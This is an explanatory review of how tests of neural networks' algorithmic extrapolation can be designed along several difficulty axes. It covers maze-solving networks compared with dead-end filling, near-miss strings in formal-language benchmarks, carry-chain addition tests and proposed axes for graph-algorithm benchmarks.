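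In the next test, the path could start at any cell. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Some paths still started at a dead end by chance, so DT-Net must have failed on more than 28% of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of open neighbours around the starting cell increased. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew, so a test that varied only size would not have found the problem.

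The mistakes were often in the starting cell or right next to it. In the training mazes the start has one open neighbour, and that neighbour is always on the path. A network could have learned to mark every open cell next to the start, a rule that fails when there are two or three of them. Knutson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't explain every mistake, since some answers were missing large parts of the path.

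To add loops, they removed each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability, which they call percolation. A 9×9 maze represents a 5×5 grid of cells and the passages between them, and removing any of its 16 remaining walls creates a loop. A 99×99 maze has 2,401 such walls. At a percolation of 0.01, about 15% of 9×9 mazes contain a loop, while a 99×99 maze contains 24 on average. The two difficulty axes are not independent, because increasing the size at a fixed percolation also adds loops.

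DT-Net's accuracy dropped quickly once percolation rose above zero, and PI-Net's results were nearly identical. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers, so too little computation can't explain the failures on loops. Unfair scoring can't explain them either, because Knutson and colleagues accepted any shortest valid path.

### Agreement with dead-end filling

When Knutson and colleagues looked at DT-Net's wrong answers, they saw that it had left the loops in. That is a known weakness of an old method called dead-end filling, which works as follows:

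1. Find every open cell, other than the start and the end, that has only one open neighbour.
2. Fill it in.
3. Repeat until no such cell is left, and mark whatever is still open as the path.

In a maze without loops, filling in dead ends leaves only the route from start to end. If the maze has a loop, each cell of the loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never fills it in, and the final picture contains the loop as well as the route.

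They programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolations. The outputs matched on 98.8% of them. On mazes without loops, this agreement shows only that DT-Net is right, because every correct solver marks the same cells. Agreement on mazes with loops is more informative, because two different procedures would be unlikely to produce the same wrong picture. PI-Net's outputs rarely matched exactly, but a single differing pixel counts as disagreement, and they usually looked like the result of dead-end filling with a few segments missing.

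Knutson and colleagues nevertheless answer "Partially" when they ask whether these networks learned an algorithm. Dead-end filling never fills in the start, so it solves a loop-free maze wherever the path begins. DT-Net can't solve these mazes from every starting point, so it can't be carrying out dead-end filling in general. Its final answers match those of dead-end filling when the path starts at a dead end. This comparison doesn't cover the steps, but Knutson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schwarzschild and others with some evidence that those agree too.

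They also tested a common explanation for why such networks extrapolate, that the internal state settles at the solution. They ran the networks for 3,000 iterations and tracked the next 400. PI-Net settled into a single state on every maze but got some of the large ones wrong. DT-Net solved every maze, but it usually ended up alternating between two states (on 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and on all 100 at 39×39). Settling was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

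### Training on mazes with loops

Because the original training mazes had no loops, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes at several levels of percolation. They retrained DT-Net, replaced PI-Net with a simpler implicit network because they had trouble adapting PI-Net's training code, and added a 30-layer feed-forward network for comparison.

Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly improved accuracy across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. The paper describes the share of looped mazes needed as tiny, but at a percolation of 0.01 it is the 15% calculated above, or more than 13,000 of the 90,000 training mazes.

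The retrained networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Their accuracy declined as the test mazes became less like the training mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match the networks' answers to any known method. The DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly.

Part of the explanation may be that loops make the task harder. Dead-end filling only needs each cell to look at its neighbours, while finding the shortest of several routes requires comparing lengths across the maze. The number of runs is another reason for caution. The reported computing time was about 10 hours per combination of network and training percolation and about 180 hours in total, which suggests 18 networks and a single run for each combination. Other groups have found that maze networks vary widely from run to run. Chance is a less likely explanation because both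 DT-Net and the implicit network lost size extrapolation, but a few more seeds would have settled the question.

### Near misses in formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings that contain two *a*s in a row. Testing whether a network has learned the rule requires strings outside the language, and the choice of those strings can make the test easy or hard. van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *MLRegTest*, built a benchmark of 1,800 regular languages (those that a finite automaton can recognise) in which the choice is a separate difficulty axis. The networks train on strings of 20 to 29 symbols, and each language has four test sets of up to 100,000 strings:

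| Test set | String length | How the strings are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Short random | 20–29 | random members and random non-members |
| Long random | 31–50 | random members and random non-members |
| Short adversarial | 20–29 | pairs, one in the language and one outside it, that differ by a single edit |
| Long adversarial | 31–50 | pairs, one in the language and one outside it, that differ by a single edit |

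Half the strings in every set belong to the language, so guessing scores 50%.

One of the languages requires two *a*s in a row, with an alphabet of 64 letters. Suppose a network learned only to check that a string has at least two *a*s anywhere. Two *a*s rarely turn up by chance in a 20-letter string, so this shortcut would correctly classify about 98% of the strings of that length in the short random test. In the adversarial test, many non-members are strings such as *…aka…*, made by inserting a letter between the two *a*s. The shortcut would wrongly accept these, and its accuracy would fall to about 76%.

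Van der Poel and colleagues trained four kinds of network on each language, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, for a total of 21,600 networks. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) in the table is similar to the LSTM but simpler.

| Network | Short random | Long random | Short adversarial | Long adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
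| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |

Their overall averages, which seem to weight the languages differently from the table, are 94.4%, 88.8%, 78.1% and 73.4%. Replacing random strings with near misses lowered the average by about 15 points, and using longer strings lowered it by about 5. The difference might have been smaller with even longer test strings, since the longest were less than twice as long as the longest training strings. But every kind of network did worse on near misses of the training length than on random strings of up to 50 symbols, and an evaluation that varied only length would have missed most of the errors.

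These figures include every trained network, and van der Poel and colleagues chose the hyperparameters without using the test sets. Some of the errors come from too little data, because the averages include networks trained on only 1,000 strings. With 100,000 strings, the GRU's accuracy averaged close to 100%, though it varied much more on languages that involve counting.

For languages that depend only on a count, such as whether the number of *a*s is even, the long random strings were harder than the short adversarial near misses. A random string already has no superficial feature that reveals the answer, so choosing near misses adds little difficulty.

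Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, found a way to make near misses for a much wider range of languages. They take a string that belongs to the language, make a random number of edits (usually very few), and check that the result no longer belongs. They generate half of their candidate non-members this way and the other half at random. Their benchmark, FLaRe, covers 18 languages, including one whose strings state a correct binary sum. The networks train on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and are tested on 5,010 strings of up to 500 symbols.

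Butoi and colleagues' main scores mix both kinds of non-member, so a score alone doesn't show which kind a network got wrong. A network that accepts every near miss but gets everything else right would score about 75%. The transformer's average over ten runs was below that on 14 of the 18 languages. When they grouped strings by the number of edits needed to turn each into a member, the transformer had the most trouble with strings one or two edits away, although its training data contained many of these.

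On binary addition, the best LSTM and the best simple recurrent network each scored 92%, but this does not mean they had nearly learned to add. Butoi and colleagues found that these networks misclassified only non-members that had the right format and a wrong sum. A network that checked for two numbers, a plus sign and an equals sign, without adding, would make the same kind of mistake. If all the errors are of this kind, the networks wrongly accepted about 16% of the non-members.

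Butoi and colleagues also reported typical runs separately from the best run. One set of results gives the average of ten runs, and another gives the best of 40 runs that used strings of up to 80 symbols to choose when to stop training. When deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, the LSTM averaged 90% and its best run reached 100%. On binary addition, the LSTM averaged 74% and its best run reached 92%, while the transformer averaged 64% and its best run reached 88%.

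### Sorting addition tests by their carries

Long carry chains are rare in random sums, so researchers who train transformers on addition now often design tests around carries. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* compares random sums with sums that have the longest carry chain possible for their length. It also changes the training data through "balanced carry sampling", which picks a carry-chain length uniformly at random, then a random sum with a chain of that length.

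That study gave its networks extra symbols that mark which digits belong together. Networks that wrote the answer from the last digit to the first still extrapolated well on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, but those that wrote it in the usual order did not extrapolate on these sums at all. A network that starts with the last digit can pass each carry along as it writes, while one that starts with the first digit must first determine whether a carry will arrive from the far end of the sum.

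*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses a test set with at least 500 sums for each length of the longest carry chain, so accuracy can be measured separately for each length. The networks started with sums of up to 10 digits and then trained for ten rounds on their own answers to longer sums, up to 19 digits. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every chain length when the answers were reversed, but with answers in the usual order it fell to 80% when a carry travelled through 20 digits.

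Long carries don't always reduce accuracy. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) also sorted sums by their carries and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Training on longer sums made a much larger difference, and networks with one way of encoding each digit's position became nearly perfect on 100-digit sums. Sorting the test by carries was still useful because it ruled out carries as an explanation for the errors, which a single average could not have done.

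*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) keeps the length fixed and changes only the structure. It trains small transformers to add two, three or four numbers between 0 and 999 and selects those with more than 97% accuracy on ordinary sums. It then tests them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, sums of closely related numbers, and sums whose result is near a point where the number of digits changes. The networks stay generally accurate, but their accuracy falls when they have more numbers to add, most clearly on the large-carry and boundary sums.

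The frequency of such carries in the training data may explain part of this. The table gives the chance that a random training sum has the largest possible carry in every column.

| Numbers added | Largest carry per column | Share of random sums with that carry in every column |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.01% |

The "hard" sums are common in training when two numbers are added, but they make up about one training sum in 9,400 when four are added, so the same test measures something quite different in the two cases.

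### More axes for graph algorithms

He, Nerem and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor*, point out that benchmarks for networks that imitate textbook algorithms still mainly train on small graphs, test on larger ones, and score the final answer. They propose also explicitly varying the graph's structure, such as how many connections it has, and the number of reasoning steps. Adding steps would test whether a network trained on short computations can chain many steps and recover from its own errors. They also suggest changing how the input is written, for example from whole numbers to decimals.

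He and colleagues suggest scoring networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against graph size, the rate at which answers break the rules of the problem, and how quickly answers improve with more computing time. They also ask researchers to justify using a network instead of the ordinary algorithm. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether the new axes would change the ranking of existing networks. The maze and language results suggest the ranking might change, since DT-Net beat PI-Net on size but lost to it when the starting cell changed.

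### Whether ambiguous training data excuses a failure

In every maze that the original DT-Net trained on, marking the shortest path produces the same picture as marking everything that dead-end filling leaves open. Training on those mazes, however long, couldn't have favoured one rule over the other. Knutson and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. They suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the data. On this view, DT-Net failed on mazes with loops because it had accurately learned a procedure that fails on them, and the researchers hadn't specified which procedure they wanted. Butoi and colleagues make the general point that any finite set of training strings allows infinitely many ways of extrapolating to longer ones.

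But this defence applies to size as well. Training on 9×9 mazes doesn't determine what a network should do with a 99×99 maze, yet researchers count success there as evidence that it learned an algorithm. If they count success on an untrained property as evidence for that claim, they also have to count failure as evidence against it. Otherwise they could blame every failure on missing training data, and no test could refute the claim.

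Both arguments are right about some of the failures. A failure doesn't show that a model failed to learn an algorithm if a sensible reading of the task fits all of the training data and gives a different answer on the test. Mazes with loops allow such a reading, so DT-Net's failures on them show only that it didn't learn to find shortest paths. In loop-free mazes with an open starting cell, only one route leads from start to end, so dead-end filling marks the same route as any other correct method. DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of those mazes, which is evidence against the claim that it learned to solve even the kind of maze it trained on. Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed standard for which changes to the test are reasonable, and some cases will be harder to judge than these.

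Long carries belong with the starting cell, because no sensible reading of addition drops a carry partway.

Ambiguity in the training data doesn't fully explain these failures. In the maze experiments, adding a few training mazes with loops fixed the failure on loops but weakened extrapolation to larger mazes, which shouldn't happen if ambiguity were the only problem. The addition results in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* are clearer evidence. Reversing the answer doesn't change the sums a network sees or their totals, so the data are equally ambiguous in both formats, yet only the networks that wrote the last digit first could handle the longest carries. The difference comes from how hard the procedure is for the network to carry out, and more varied training sums might not remove it.
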